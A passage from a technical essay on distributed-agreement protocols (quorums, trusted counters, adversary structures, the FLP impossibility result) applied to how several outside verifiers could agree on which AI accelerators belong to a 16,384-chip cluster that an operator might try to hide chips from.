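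A majority rule prevents this. If a list becomes final only when 8,193 chips have signed it, any two final lists share at least two signers. An intact chip signs only one list per interval, unless a restart erases its record of having signed. The two groups can therefore each collect only 8,192 signatures, and the verifiers receive no list instead of two.

The operator can still hide up to 8,191 chips, because a final list needs only 8,193. The rule also works only if the verifiers know in advance that the cluster has 16,384 chips. If they believe it has 8,192, the operator can show each half of the cluster to a different verifier, and both lists will look complete. The correct total has to come from outside the protocol, for example from purchase records or an inspection.

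A designer can make the chips refuse to sign two lists, but can't make the operator deliver their signatures. The operator controls every host, so it can exceed any limit on faults at any time and leave the cluster without a list.

### Counters and logs against equivocation

The splitting trick uses different chips to sign different lists, but an operator can also make a single machine equivocate. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) explains that Byzantine agreement normally needs $n > 3f$ because faulty machines can equivocate. If something prevents this, such as a broadcast channel on which everyone hears the same message, $n > 2f$ is enough.

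In the smallest case, three machines vote on the membership list, one of them is dishonest, and two votes make a list final. The dishonest machine votes for one list with the first honest machine and for a different list with the second, so both lists become final. The usual remedy is to add a fourth machine and require three votes. Any two sets of three voters then share two machines, and at least one of those is honest.

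Protected hardware reduces the number of machines needed. If a component inside each machine can sign only one vote per interval, a dishonest machine can't vote twice, and three machines are enough to tolerate one that is dishonest. In general, tolerating $f$ faulty participants takes $2f+1$ participants instead of $3f+1$. Any two groups of $f+1$ voters out of $2f+1$ share at least one machine, and even if that machine is dishonest, it can't vote both ways. The four verifiers can tolerate one faulty participant with or without protected hardware. With a fifth verifier, protected hardware would raise the limit from one to two.

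*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) describes two of the devices that can do this. *Attested append-only memory* (A2M) is a protected log. A machine adds a message and receives a signed statement of the message's position in the log, and nobody can alter earlier entries. TrInc replaces the log with a counter. The machine gives TrInc a message and a number, and TrInc signs them only if the number is higher than any it has used before. The signature also covers the previous number, so a recipient can detect a gap.

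MinBFT, a protocol built on an even simpler counter, detects equivocation. Bessani, Correia and colleagues explain in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) that a dishonest leader can still certify two conflicting statements, but the counter gives them different numbers. For example, the operator's head server might certify one list as statement 12 and send it to the first verifier, then certify another as statement 13 and send it to the second. The second verifier would notice that statement 12 is missing and accept nothing more until it arrives. If it did arrive, the verifier would have proof of the conflict.

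A later protocol, Hybster, prevents equivocation. A fixed rule determines the number for each statement, and the tamper-resistant component signs only one statement per number. For membership lists, the number could come from the time interval, so the component would certify only one list for nine o'clock. A verifier could accept that list without examining the server's earlier statements.

Both methods can fail if the machine can choose between counters. As Bessani and colleagues point out, a counter never signs the same number twice, but a second counter can sign a number that the first has already signed. An operator with thousands of protected processors could have thousands of counters. The verifiers must therefore decide beforehand which component may certify the list.

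### Why signatures must be transferable

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that preventing equivocation does not remove the $n > 3f$ requirement for asynchronous agreement unless participants can also pass on proof of what they received. With both properties, designers can convert crash-tolerant protocols into Byzantine-tolerant ones without adding machines. The Decentralized Thoughts blog post *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) states that when $n \le 3f$, neither property alone is sufficient for *reliable broadcast*, a protocol for delivering one sender's message consistently to everyone.

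Suppose the head server sends its list to the first verifier and nothing to the second, and the first verifier forwards the list. If the list's authentication code uses a secret key that only the server and the first verifier hold, the second verifier can't check the code. It therefore can't tell whether the list is genuine or the first verifier made it up while the server's real list is still on its way. A digital signature solves this problem because the second verifier can check it too.

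The GPU's signature is transferable in this sense, so any verifier can confirm that the chip signed the report. But only the verifier that chose the nonce can tell that the report is fresh, because a dishonest verifier could have given the nonce to the operator weeks earlier. The four verifiers could avoid this by each contributing a random number to a shared nonce, with a procedure that stops anyone from choosing their number after seeing the others.

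### Hardware that works across a divided network

Counters and logs stop a machine from contradicting itself, but an operator can still keep two groups of honest machines apart. Ben-David and Nayak show that some other kinds of protected hardware offer more. They classify devices by *unidirectionality*, which means that in each round, if two correct machines send each other a message, at least one must receive the other's before it starts its next round.

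Shared memory provides unidirectional rounds if each machine has a slot that only it can write to and everyone can read. Each machine writes its message before reading all the slots, so whichever of two machines writes second must find the first one's entry. Counters and logs can't provide the same guarantee when $f > 1$. Ben-David and Nayak show this by comparing three scenarios, in a proof similar to the splitting argument. Two correct machines each continue without the other, because neither can rule out that the other has failed. Unidirectional rounds, however, can do everything that counters and logs do, as long as there are at least $2f+1$ machines.

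For the example cluster, this suggests a noticeboard that the verifiers run outside the operator's building. Protected components would post their chips' statements and read the board before signing a list. If groups A and B both reached it, at least one would find the other's entries and could refuse to sign an incomplete list. The operator could still cut off either group, but a group that couldn't read the board wouldn't sign anything. Because the operator carries the messages, the components would need to check that what they read was genuine and current.

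The $2f+1$ result is also limited to *weak* agreement, in which the participants may settle on a dishonest participant's proposal. Ben-David and Nayak note that *strong* agreement, which allows only the proposals of correct participants, still requires $n > 3f$ in asynchronous and partially synchronous systems, even with this hardware. A group of $2f+1$ machines can therefore agree on a false list. To prevent that, each machine has to check the signed report behind every entry before it votes.

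### The dispute over smaller groups

Not everyone accepts that $2f+1$ is the best use of protected hardware. Gupta and colleagues, whose paper *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023) prompted the reply by Bessani and colleagues, proposed keeping $3f+1$ machines and using the hardware to make them faster. The reply quotes three objections to smaller groups:

- A client may never get an answer that it can trust. It needs $f+1$ matching replies, but perhaps only one honest machine has completed the request.
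- An attacker may restart a protected component from an old saved state, so that it signs the same numbers again.
- A single counter forces machines to handle requests one after another.

Bessani and colleagues accept that the missing replies are a problem, but say that some protocols with $3f+1$ machines have it too. They propose that each machine forward any decision it reaches to the others, and calculate that this adds 2% to the number of messages when $f = 10$ and the machines decide on 500 requests at a time. They answer the objection about speed by overlapping requests and using several counters. Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025), in *Not eXactly Byzantine*, give some experimental support for this answer. Their protocol, which uses protected components in parallel, handled more requests per second than MinBFT and a newer rival in every test, with up to 40 machines.

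The group that replied includes designers of MinBFT and Hybster, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its arguments about replies and speed are easy to check. Speed hardly matters to verifiers who want one list an hour.

Restarts matter much more, because the operator controls the power. Hybster's component never saves its signing secret or counter to disk during normal operation, so it can't sign after an unplanned restart. Bessani and colleagues conclude that the attack causes a crash, not a false statement. Their argument depends on an administrator, who attests each component at installation, gives it the shared signing secret, and reinstalls the secret and counter after planned maintenance. In the example cluster, that administrator would normally work for the operator. An administrator who kept a copy of the secret could forge any statement, and one who reinstalled an old counter could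 make the component reuse counter values. Their argument therefore holds for this cluster only if the verifiers, or someone they trust, do the administrator's job.

### Moving protection to the network card

Recent designs try to shrink the protected part or move it somewhere more convenient. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the network card, which adds an authentication code to each outgoing message, computed from the message, a counter and the card's identity. The receiving card checks the code and accepts the message only if its counter value is the next one expected. Software on the host can't skip this step, and the design doesn't depend on which processor the host has.

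Giantsidi and colleagues argue that a small component is easier to verify. They estimate that Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines requires trusting at least two million lines of code, including a whole Linux kernel. They verified their own card's protocols with a formal proof tool and report up to six times the throughput of systems that rely on protected processors.

A card like this could stop a server from sending different lists to different verifiers, but it would not show which accelerators were in the server. Its authentication codes use secret keys that the cards share, so a verifier would need a trusted card of its own to check them.

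Leinweber and Hartenstein make a different trade-off by assuming that operators don't attack their own protected hardware. This is reasonable for the regulated groups they have in mind, such as transport companies that share a ticketing system, but it would be a poor assumption for an AI developer that wants to hide chips. It might suit the four verifiers if each ran one of the voting machines, though a verifier with a strong interest in the result could also be tempted to attack its own.

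### When keys leak

If someone steals the key of an accelerator that is only listed, the damage is one false entry out of 16,384, though copies of the key could also appear in other clusters' lists. Stealing the key of a component that takes part in the agreement does more harm. Herzog and colleagues demonstrated their dispatcher with a program that chooses the highest-priority node still running as leader. An attacker with that node's key would pass attestation and lead the group, and a protocol designed only for crashes would have no defence.

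A designer can allow for some stolen keys by requiring more signatures. Let $c$ be the number of participants whose keys may be stolen, $f$ the number that may fail in any way, including those $c$, and $q$ the number of signatures that make a list final. Two final lists share at least $2q - n$ signers. If this is more than $c$, at least one shared signer is intact and can't have signed both. The honest participants must also be able to reach $q$ signatures without the $f$ faulty ones. Together,

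$$2q - n > c, \qquad q \le n - f, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n \ge 2f + c + 1.$$

With no stolen keys, tolerating $f$ faulty participants takes $2f+1$ participants in total. If every faulty participant may have a stolen key, it takes $3f+1$, the same as without protected hardware. Allowing for a small number of stolen keys adds few signatures. If all 16,384 accelerators had signing components and up to 100 keys might be stolen, a list would need 8,243 signatures instead of 8,193.

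This calculation assumes that one theft exposes only one participant. Hybster's components share a signing secret, so breaking into one would expose them all. Giving each component its own key is safer but makes the protocol slower.

A flaw across a whole product line has the same effect as a shared secret. If every accelerator in the cluster is the same model and an attacker learns how to extract that model's keys, $c$ could equal $n$, and no number of signatures would be enough. Stealing a key that certifies other keys is at least as bad. Revocation works poorly here because revoking one chip's certificate removes only that chip from the list, while if NVIDIA revokes the model's certificate, every accelerator is removed, including the honest ones.

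A thief can also use the stolen key to sign a false report with an old date, which puts older lists in doubt. The verifiers can limit this by exchanging a cryptographic fingerprint of each list on the day they receive it. They could later show that the list existed before the leak became known, but they still couldn't rule out that someone secretly had the key earlier.

### When the parties don't trust the maker

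All of these designs require trusting the maker of the protected hardware. Giantsidi and colleagues state that they trust the card's manufacturer, supply chain and physical package. The example cluster relies on NVIDIA in the same way. A dishonest maker could certify chips that don't exist or build in a hidden way to extract keys. Verifiers from different countries may worry that a government could force a maker to do either.

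*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concludes that no single technique for checking a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might insert malicious circuitry through an outside supplier, alter individual transistors, or swap the silicon inside the package. Nobody can patch these changes once the chip is in use.

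One response is to require signatures from two components, each built by a maker that a different party trusts. For example, an entry would count only if the accelerator and a separately made monitoring device in the same server had both signed it. A false entry would require both makers to be dishonest, or both keys to be stolen. However, either component could keep an honest accelerator off the list by refusing to sign, so this improves soundness but weakens completeness.

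Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it, let the operator monitor exactly what the device sends to the verifier. Each side can then check the data with its own equipment. The device is meant to reveal undeclared work in a known cluster. It wouldn't produce a membership list, because the proposal doesn't cover undeclared hardware.

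If the operator had to send its list through a single fibre that a splitter divided among the four verifiers, all of them would receive the same signal. This would be a physical version of the broadcast channel that Jaffe and colleagues describe. It would prevent the operator from sending different lists over that fibre, and it would not require a protected chip. The verifiers would have to inspect the fibre and its branches, since the operator could otherwise insert equipment after the splitter and change what one of them receives.

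## Deciding who must agree on the membership list

A single verifier that challenges all 16,384 accelerators itself doesn't need a consensus protocol, because nobody else holds a list that could conflict with its own. It can take the list straight from the signed reports. The operator can still make the list wrong by hiding servers or relaying challenges, but a vote wouldn't fix either problem.

Agreement matters in two situations. Several verifiers may need to hold the same list, for example because a treaty attaches consequences to it. Or the accelerators may have to act on the list without a verifier to supply it. A chip might exchange data only with listed chips, or stop working if the list exceeds a licensed size.

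### The list and the machines that maintain it

In most research on group membership, the members of a group maintain the list of members. Schiper and Toueg's *From Set Membership to Group Membership* separates maintaining the list from being on it. In its *set membership* problem, several processes (running programs, usually on different computers) maintain a set of items and agree on each successive version of it. The items can be anything, such as addresses on a mailing list or unsold seats on a flight. *Group membership* is the special case in which the items are some of the processes themselves.

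Schiper and Toueg's simplest design uses one server that never fails. Processes send it requests to add or remove items, and it carries them out in order and sends everyone the updated list. Since real servers do fail, the next design replaces it with $2f+1$ copies, up to $f$ of which may crash. The copies don't have to be on the list, and their number doesn't depend on its length, so a verifier worried about its own equipment could run three computers and survive the crash of one, whether the list has eight entries or 16,384. The design covers only crashes and similar benign failures, so tolerating verifiers that may lie requires more copies. It also needs randomness or some assumption about timing, as consensus does.

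In the example cluster, this distinction determines what $n$ and $f$ count. If the accelerators must agree, $n$ is 16,384 and $f$ has to cover every chip that the operator can silence or corrupt. If the four verifiers must agree, $n$ is 4, $f$ is the number of dishonest verifiers, and the accelerators are only items on the list. Corrupted chips can still make the list false, but they can't make two honest verifiers hold different lists. Schiper and Toueg wrote about ordinary computers, so applying their distinction to this cluster is an inference.

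Chips that must act on the list don't need to agree on anything themselves if the verifiers agree on the list and sign it, and each chip checks their signatures before it acts. An operator could keep a new list from reaching a chip, so the chip would have to stop working when its old list expires.

### How many participants an agreement needs

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gave the first of the classical limits. Its problem resembles the interactive consistency problem in the previous section, except that only the honest participants must end up with the same vector. The paper proved that this is possible without signatures only if $n \ge 3f+1$. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) recast the result as a story about generals, more than two-thirds of whom must be loyal.

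To see why, suppose there are three verifiers, A, B and C, and that A and B are honest. C tells A that the cluster has 16,384 chips and tells B that it has 16,000. When A and B compare these numbers, B tells A that C said 16,000. A can't tell whether C gave them different numbers or B is lying about what C said. B has the same problem with A's report.

If C has to sign its statements, B can pass on proof of what C said. Pease and colleagues proved that honest participants can then agree however many of the others are faulty. A faulty sender can still sign a second list, hold it back until the last round of messages and show it to only one participant. A post by Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains how a protocol by Dolev and Strong prevents this. In round one, a participant accepts a list that the sender has signed. In round two, it accepts a list only if someone else has signed it too,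 and each later round requires one more signature. If at most $f$ participants are faulty, a list that arrives in round $f+1$ with $f+1$ signatures has been signed by at least one honest participant, who has already sent it to everyone. A participant that ends up with exactly one list adopts it. Otherwise it records that the sender gave no valid list.

Both results assume a synchronous network. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out the limits for networks that can delay messages for an unknown period. Another post by Decentralized Thoughts (2019) proves that synchronous consensus takes at least $f+1$ rounds in the worst case, even if participants only crash.

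| Network and faults | Requirement | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, Byzantine, no signatures | $n \ge 3f+1$ | A participant can't tell a liar from someone who misreports what others said | Pease and colleagues |
| Synchronous, Byzantine, one sender broadcasts a signed value | Any $f < n$ | Nobody can alter a signed value, and forwarding exposes a sender that signs two | Pease and colleagues |
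| Synchronous, Byzantine, signatures, every participant starts with its own value | $n \ge 2f+1$ | If half may lie, each half can back a different value and look equally honest | Ben-David and Nayak |
| Partially synchronous, Byzantine, with or without signatures | $n \ge 3f+1$ | A participant can wait for only $n-f$ replies, and any two groups of that size must share more than $f$ members | Dwork and colleagues |
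| Partially synchronous, crash or omission | $n \ge 2f+1$ | Any two groups of $n-f$ must share at least one member | Dwork and colleagues |
| Synchronous, even with crash faults only | $f+1$ rounds in the worst case | A new failure in each round can keep the others undecided | Decentralized Thoughts |

The two rows for signed messages in a synchronous network are easy to confuse. Microsoft's web page for *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* states that $2f+1$ participants are enough with signatures, while the paper proves the result for any number. The number needed depends on the task. A broadcast has one sender, and if the sender cheats, the others only have to agree on what to record. When every participant starts with its own value, the outcome must also be consistent with the honest participants' values. If four verifiers split two against two and up to two of them may be lying,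 nothing in the messages shows which side is honest.

In a partially synchronous network, signatures don't reduce the number of participants required. The trusted components described earlier reduce it to $2f+1$, but only for weak agreement.

These limits favour a small group of voters. With $f=1$, four verifiers need two rounds in the worst case, whereas 16,384 accelerators tolerating 8,191 faults among themselves would need 8,192. Randomised protocols usually finish much faster. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes one for $n=2f+1$ that takes ten rounds on average if the adversary chooses its victims in advance, and sixteen if a stronger adversary chooses them as the protocol runs. The expected amount of communication still grows with the square of $n$, which is about 268 million for the 16,384 accelerators and 16 for the four verifiers.

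Some protocols stay safe even when they misidentify which participants have failed. *The Inherent Price of Indulgence*, by Dutta and Guerraoui, proves that these protocols need at least $f+2$ rounds even when every message arrives on time. For four verifiers that means three rounds instead of two, which is a small delay to accept if the connection between two capitals might fail.

### Honest chips that an outsider can't pick out

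Signed broadcast guarantees that honest participants agree with one another, however many others are faulty. If the accelerators run it among themselves, however, a verifier outside the protocol may be unable to tell from their answers which membership list is correct. Suppose that only three of the 16,384 chips are honest. Those three will agree on a list, but when the verifier queries every chip, the other 16,381 can all return a different one.

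The guarantee doesn't help the verifier, because it applies only to honest participants and the verifier doesn't know which those are. Pease and colleagues note that their algorithm need not reveal which participants are faulty. The verifier would favour the liars if it took the most common answer.

An outsider can safely adopt an answer that at least $f+1$ participants give, because at least one of them must be honest. But the honest participants can supply $f+1$ matching answers only if there are that many of them, so $n-f \ge f+1$, or $n \ge 2f+1$. If half or more are dishonest, they can run the whole protocol among themselves and produce a second record with valid signatures, which looks as good to the outsider as the first.

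A verifier avoids the problem by taking part in the protocol, because the guarantee then covers that verifier directly. But once all four verifiers take part, there is little reason for the chips to vote too.

### Counting owners instead of machines

All the limits so far treat participants as interchangeable, so any $f$ might fail. This poorly describes machines that share an owner, because their faults aren't independent.

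An *adversary structure* replaces the number $f$ with a list of the sets of participants that can fail together. Brazitikos and Zikas (2025), in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-party Computation*, state the basic condition, which Hirt and Maurer proved for synchronous networks without signatures. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all participants and $\mathcal{Z}$ the collection of sets that may turn Byzantine together. Agreement is possible exactly when no three of these sets cover everyone:

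$$A_i \cup A_j \cup A_k \ne \Pi \quad \text{for all } A_i, A_j, A_k \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every set of up to $f$ participants, three of these sets can cover at most $3f$ participants, so the condition becomes the familiar $n > 3f$.

Suppose eight machines vote on the membership list. Government A owns five of them, and governments B, C and D own one each. If the designer only counts machines, the protocol can tolerate two that send false messages, because $8 \ge 3 \times 2 + 1$. If at most one government is dishonest at a time, the designer can instead group the machines into four sets, one per government. Any three of these sets leave out at least one machine, so agreement is possible even if all five of A's machines send false messages. The protocol has to use the sets in its voting rule, because A would win a simple majority vote.

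If the accelerators vote, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains $\Pi$ itself because one operator controls every host, so a single set covers everyone. The condition fails however many chips the cluster has, because each chip the operator adds also joins the set that can fail. Splitting the cluster between two or three owners doesn't satisfy the condition either, because at most three sets still cover everyone. Without signatures, agreement needs at least four owners who won't cheat together. By the same reasoning, the $2f+1$ limits become a condition that no two sets cover everyone, which takes at least three owners.

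Tamper-resistant chips don't change this conclusion. Brazitikos and Zikas also allow for omission faults. Each scenario in their model has a set $A_i$ of Byzantine participants and a larger set $\Omega_i$, which contains those in $A_i$ and any whose messages the adversary can block. Their condition for agreement, again in a synchronous network without signatures, is

$$A_i \cup A_j \cup A_k \cup (\Omega_i \cap \Omega_j) \ne \Pi.$$

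If no chip can lie, the sets $A_i$ are empty. But the operator can block any chip's messages, so one scenario has $\Omega_i = \Pi$. The condition must also hold when $i$ and $j$ are both this scenario, but then the intersection is $\Pi$, so the condition fails. This matches the earlier conclusion that the operator can always prevent the cluster from producing a list.

This formula may allow too many faults when the numbers are close to the limit. If up to $b$ participants can lie and up to $w$ others can lose messages in both directions, it reduces to $3b + w < n$, but Brazitikos and Zikas also quote $3b + 2w < n$ as the exact limit for those faults. The formula would allow two omission faults among four participants, which the splitting argument in the previous section rules out. The step of their protocol that detects blocked messages adds a condition, $\Omega_i \cup \Omega_j \ne \Pi$,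 which excludes this case. It seems prudent to require both the formula and this condition, and to use $3b + 2w < n$ when only the numbers of faults are available. The result for a single owner doesn't depend on which version is right.

### Lies and lost messages together

The four verifiers have separate owners, but their connections can still fail. One verifier may be dishonest while another has a broken link, and tolerating both faults would require seven verifiers if both were treated as dishonest. Researchers have found that counting the two kinds of fault separately reduces the number of verifiers needed.

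Zikas, Hauser and Maurer, in *Realistic Failures in Secure Multi-party Computation*, distinguish participants whose outgoing messages may disappear from those whose incoming messages may. With up to $b$ liars, $s$ participants that have trouble sending and $r$ that have trouble receiving, they proved that agreement without signatures is possible in a synchronous network exactly when

$$3b + s + r < n.$$

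A participant with trouble in both directions counts in both $s$ and $r$. With four verifiers and one liar, the left side is already 3, so the condition does not allow any broken links.

A participant that receives nothing can't tell whether the sender stayed silent on purpose, the sender's link is down, or its own link is down. Zikas and colleagues solve this by sending each message through every participant. Suppose there are six participants, with at most one liar, one that has trouble sending and one that has trouble receiving. The sender gives its message to all six, and each forwards it to the recipient or reports that nothing arrived. At most two of the six, the liar and the one that has trouble sending, can fail to send the recipient anything. If the recipient hears nothing from more than two, it knows that its own link is faulty, tells the others and drops out. Otherwise it accepts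 a message that at least two participants have forwarded, since only one of them can be lying.

Zikas and colleagues call a participant that drops out in this way a *zombie*. A verifier with a faulty connection should drop out instead of publishing a list that conflicts with everyone else's. The same behaviour would be a problem in an accelerator, because an operator could block a chip's incoming messages to make it leave the protocol while it went on training a model.

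Signatures reduce the cost of a liar from three participants to two. The synchronous protocol that Kamp, Loss and colleagues, in *OmniBA*, presented in 2026 works when

$$2b + s + r < n.$$

Four verifiers can then tolerate one that lies and one that has trouble sending messages. Five can also tolerate one that has trouble receiving them. An earlier protocol by Loss and Stern reached the same limit, but its expected communication grew with the fifth power of $n$, while OmniBA's grows with the square. If fewer than half of the participants are faulty in any way, OmniBA takes about 18 rounds on average.

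For four verifiers, the saving in communication hardly matters. OmniBA's main drawback here is that it doesn't allow the same participant to have trouble both sending and receiving, even though a broken link often fails in both directions. Kamp and colleagues list two other recent protocols that allow this but need more rounds. All of these results are for ordinary computers, and none covers a partially synchronous network. Brazitikos and Zikas describe partial synchrony as an open direction for their own kind of result.

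### Four verifiers, one of them dishonest

Without signatures, a group needs at least four participants to tolerate one liar, so the example's four outside parties are just enough. They should exchange messages over lines that the operator doesn't control. A synchronous network is then a reasonable assumption, because governments can agree to allow a day for each round.

Pease and colleagues give a procedure for this case. In round one, each verifier sends its information to the other three. In round two, each passes on what it heard. Every verifier then has three reports of what each of the others said, one direct and two second-hand. It records whatever appears in at least two of those reports, or a blank if all three differ.

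Suppose D is dishonest and tells A that the cluster has 16,000 chips, but tells B and C that it has 16,384. After round two, A has a direct report of 16,000 and second-hand reports of 16,384 from B and C, so it records 16,384 for D. B has a direct report of 16,384 and second-hand reports of 16,000 from A and 16,384 from C, so it also records 16,384, as does C. If D gives each of them a different number, all three record a blank. D can also lie about what A said, but B and C each have A's direct report and the other's honest confirmation, which outvote D's lie.

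The information the verifiers exchange matters as much as the procedure they follow. If they vote on whole lists, two lists that differ by a single server count as different votes. NVIDIA's appraisal service might time out when A checks server 12, when B checks server 300 and when C checks server 1,500. The honest verifiers would then start with three different lists, so the usual validity condition would not constrain the result, and the vote could end with D's list or with no list.

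It is better for the verifiers to exchange the signed reports they have collected. At the end of the procedure, all the honest verifiers have the same four collections and can apply the same rule to them. A sensible rule is to list every accelerator that has a valid report in at least one collection. A's collection then supplies the reports from server 300, and B's supplies those from server 12. D can withhold reports, but it can't remove a chip whose valid report an honest verifier has collected. It also can't add a chip without a valid report, although a relayed report would pass. The rule depends on the shared nonce described in the previous section. The sources here include no published protocol for AI chips that works this way, but each part of it is standard.

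### What signed votes prove

The unsigned procedure lets A, B and C agree, but it doesn't let them prove anything to a fifth party. If A complains that D said 16,000, D can answer that A invented it. Signatures remove this defence. Dwork and colleagues allow a faulty sender to sign and send two different values, but if D does this, the two signed values together prove D's misconduct, just as two conflicting lists would expose a host.

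For this to work, each signature must cover the interval and the round of voting as well as the list. Otherwise D could claim that the shorter list was for Tuesday, or that it was a draft. The verifiers must also agree in advance which key belongs to whom, and that signing two different lists for the same interval and round counts as misconduct.

Even then, the two signatures prove only that someone with D's key signed both lists. They don't show which list, if either, is correct. D might claim that someone stole its key, so the parties may want a rule that each is responsible for its key until it reports a theft.

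D can be dishonest in other ways that leave no such evidence. If D signs the same false list for everyone, there is no contradiction to find. The others can at least reject any listed chip for which D can't produce a valid report. But if D leaves chips off the list or doesn't vote at all, D can blame the network, and nobody can disprove it.

### When two verifiers collude

Suppose C and D cheat, perhaps because the operator has made a deal with them. If the verifiers use a protocol for partially synchronous networks, a list becomes final once three of the four have signed it, matching the $2f+1$ acknowledgements that Dwork and colleagues require. C and D sign one list with A and another with B. Each list has three valid signatures, so A and B each consider a different list final, and agreement fails.

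The failure leaves evidence, because C and D have each signed both lists. In general, the overlap formula from the previous section, $2q - n$, gives at least $f+1$ shared signers when $n = 3f+1$ and $q = n - f$. If both lists became final in the same round of voting, the cheats therefore can't break the agreement without exposing more verifiers than the design was meant to tolerate. Many protocols let an honest participant change its vote in a later round under certain conditions, so the verifiers would also have to keep the messages that justified each change.

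C and D may prefer to do nothing. A and B can then supply only two signatures, which is too few to make a list final, and C and D have signed nothing that incriminates them. An operator that wants to avoid a final list would therefore benefit from two verifiers that keep reporting technical problems.

In a synchronous network with signed broadcasts, A and B still agree on what each of the four verifiers said, because signed broadcast tolerates any number of faults, though they need three rounds instead of two. But C and D can jointly publish a different result. An outside body such as a court would then see two verifiers backing each result, and couldn't tell from the votes alone which pair to believe. It would have to examine the chips' signed reports or send inspectors.

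Adding verifiers is the direct remedy. Tolerating any two colluding verifiers takes seven verifiers in a partially synchronous network, or five in a synchronous one with signatures. Seven independent parties may be hard to find. When the likely alliances are known, fewer may be enough if the protocol uses an adversary structure, which lists the sets of verifiers that might cheat together. Suppose A and B are allies who might cheat together, while C and D would each cheat only alone. The sets {A, B}, {C} and {D} cover all four verifiers, so four isn't enough. With a fifth, independent verifier E, any three sets leave out at least one verifier. The five can then reach agreement in a synchronous network without signatures, even if A and B both lie.

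This only works if the parties are right about who might cooperate with whom. Two rival governments are unlikely to falsify a list together, but a government may be willing to falsify a list of chips that belong to a company in its own country, and its allies may go along with it. When choosing verifiers, the parties should therefore consider each one's ties to the operator as well as to the other verifiers.

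## Deciding when a silent chip counts as absent

Once the four verifiers have pooled their signed reports, they can list every accelerator with a valid report, but they still need a rule for how long to wait for the others. Suppose they challenge every chip every ten minutes, and the eight accelerators in server 300 don't answer the nine o'clock challenge. At some point the verifiers have to close the nine o'clock list, even if those eight chips still haven't answered.

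A valid reply proves only that someone used this chip's key to sign this nonce after the verifiers created it and before the reply reached them. If the exchange took two seconds, the verifiers can date the signature to within two seconds. But a host can hold the reply back and deliver it a day later. The signature is still valid, but it could have been made at any moment during that day, and the chip may have left the building since.

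When a chip is silent, the verifiers know only that no reply arrived in time. They can't tell a broken server from one the operator has put in storage, or from one whose chips are running another job while the operator blocks their replies. The verifiers risk completeness if they leave the chips off the list and soundness if they include them.

### Why waiting longer doesn't settle it

In an asynchronous network, a reply can take arbitrarily long, so a verifier can't tell an absent chip from a slow one however long it waits. A verifier working alone can set a deadline and publish a list that might be wrong, but several verifiers that need the same list may never finish agreeing on it.

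Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such a network if even one participant might crash. The result holds even when no participant sends false messages, the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, the participants choose between only two values, and only one of them has to reach a decision. The participants have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts, and they have no other way to detect a crash.

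Suppose the verifiers A, B, C and D are voting on whether server 300 goes on the list. Fischer and colleagues call a state of the whole system *bivalent* if either result is still possible. Their argument has three steps:

1. *Some starting votes leave the result open.* Certain starting votes can end in "on" and others in "off", or there would be no point in voting. Anyone can get from the first set of votes to the second by changing one verifier's vote at a time. If the starting votes always fixed the result, then at some point changing a single vote, say C's, would flip it. But C might crash before it sends anything. A, B and D would then have the same information in both cases and would have to reach the same result, which is a contradiction.
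2. *The network can deliver any waiting message and still leave the result open.* Suppose instead that delivering a certain message to C always settled the result, however long the network held it back. There would then be a moment when delivering it immediately leads to "on", but delivering it after one more step leads to "off". If another verifier takes that extra step, the order can't matter, because neither step affects the other. If C takes it, then C might also crash at that moment, and the other three would have to decide without it. But C may only be slow, and its next steps could still lead to either result, so the others can't safely have decided.
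3. *The network can repeat this forever.* It gives each verifier its turn and delivers the oldest waiting message each time, after whatever other deliveries keep the result open.

In the resulting endless run, no verifier crashes and every message arrives, but the verifiers still fail to agree, only because a crash was possible.

In the proof, agreement fails only if delays fall in exactly the wrong pattern again and again, which is unlikely to happen by accident. An operator that carried the verifiers' messages could try to create that pattern, which gives the verifiers another reason to use their own lines. Fischer and colleagues write that such problems may be solvable in practice, with more realistic timing assumptions or a weaker requirement such as finishing with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the participants are alive at the start and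 none of them dies during the vote. No participant needs to know in advance which of the others are dead, so the difficulty comes from crashes that happen partway through.

### Expelling the suspects

Group membership looks easier than consensus, which must let a slow but honest participant take part. A group that maintains its own membership can expel a slow member that it suspects has failed and shut it down, so the suspicion becomes true.

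*On the Impossibility of Group Membership* (Chandra, Hadzilacos and colleagues, 1996) proved that no protocol can solve *primary-partition* membership in an asynchronous system where members may crash, even if the protocol is allowed to remove or kill working members that it wrongly suspects. In primary-partition membership, the group has only one official sequence of views, even if the network splits.

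An informal example shows why killing a silent chip doesn't help. Suppose chips A and B hear nothing from each other. The group could carry on after removing either one, but the remaining members have to agree on which, and choosing between two outcomes is the consensus problem again. A full proof has to cover many more cases.

The result rules out a protocol that always keeps one agreed sequence of views up to date when message delays have no limit. It still allows a protocol that never produces conflicting lists but sometimes stalls, or one that lets each side of a split network keep its own list. It doesn't apply to a single list-keeper that never fails, such as the server in Schiper and Toueg's simplest design.

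Killing has a different use for AI chips, because forcing a silent chip to stop computing lets the verifiers safely leave it off later lists. Suppose each chip needed a permit signed by the verifiers and stopped working when the permit expired after thirty minutes. An operator that blocked a chip's messages would then lose the use of the chip when its permit ran out. The verifiers might still disagree about the list, but the silent chip would soon be idle. This scheme is an inference from the theory, and it would require chips designed to enforce the permits.

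### Asking for less, or assuming more

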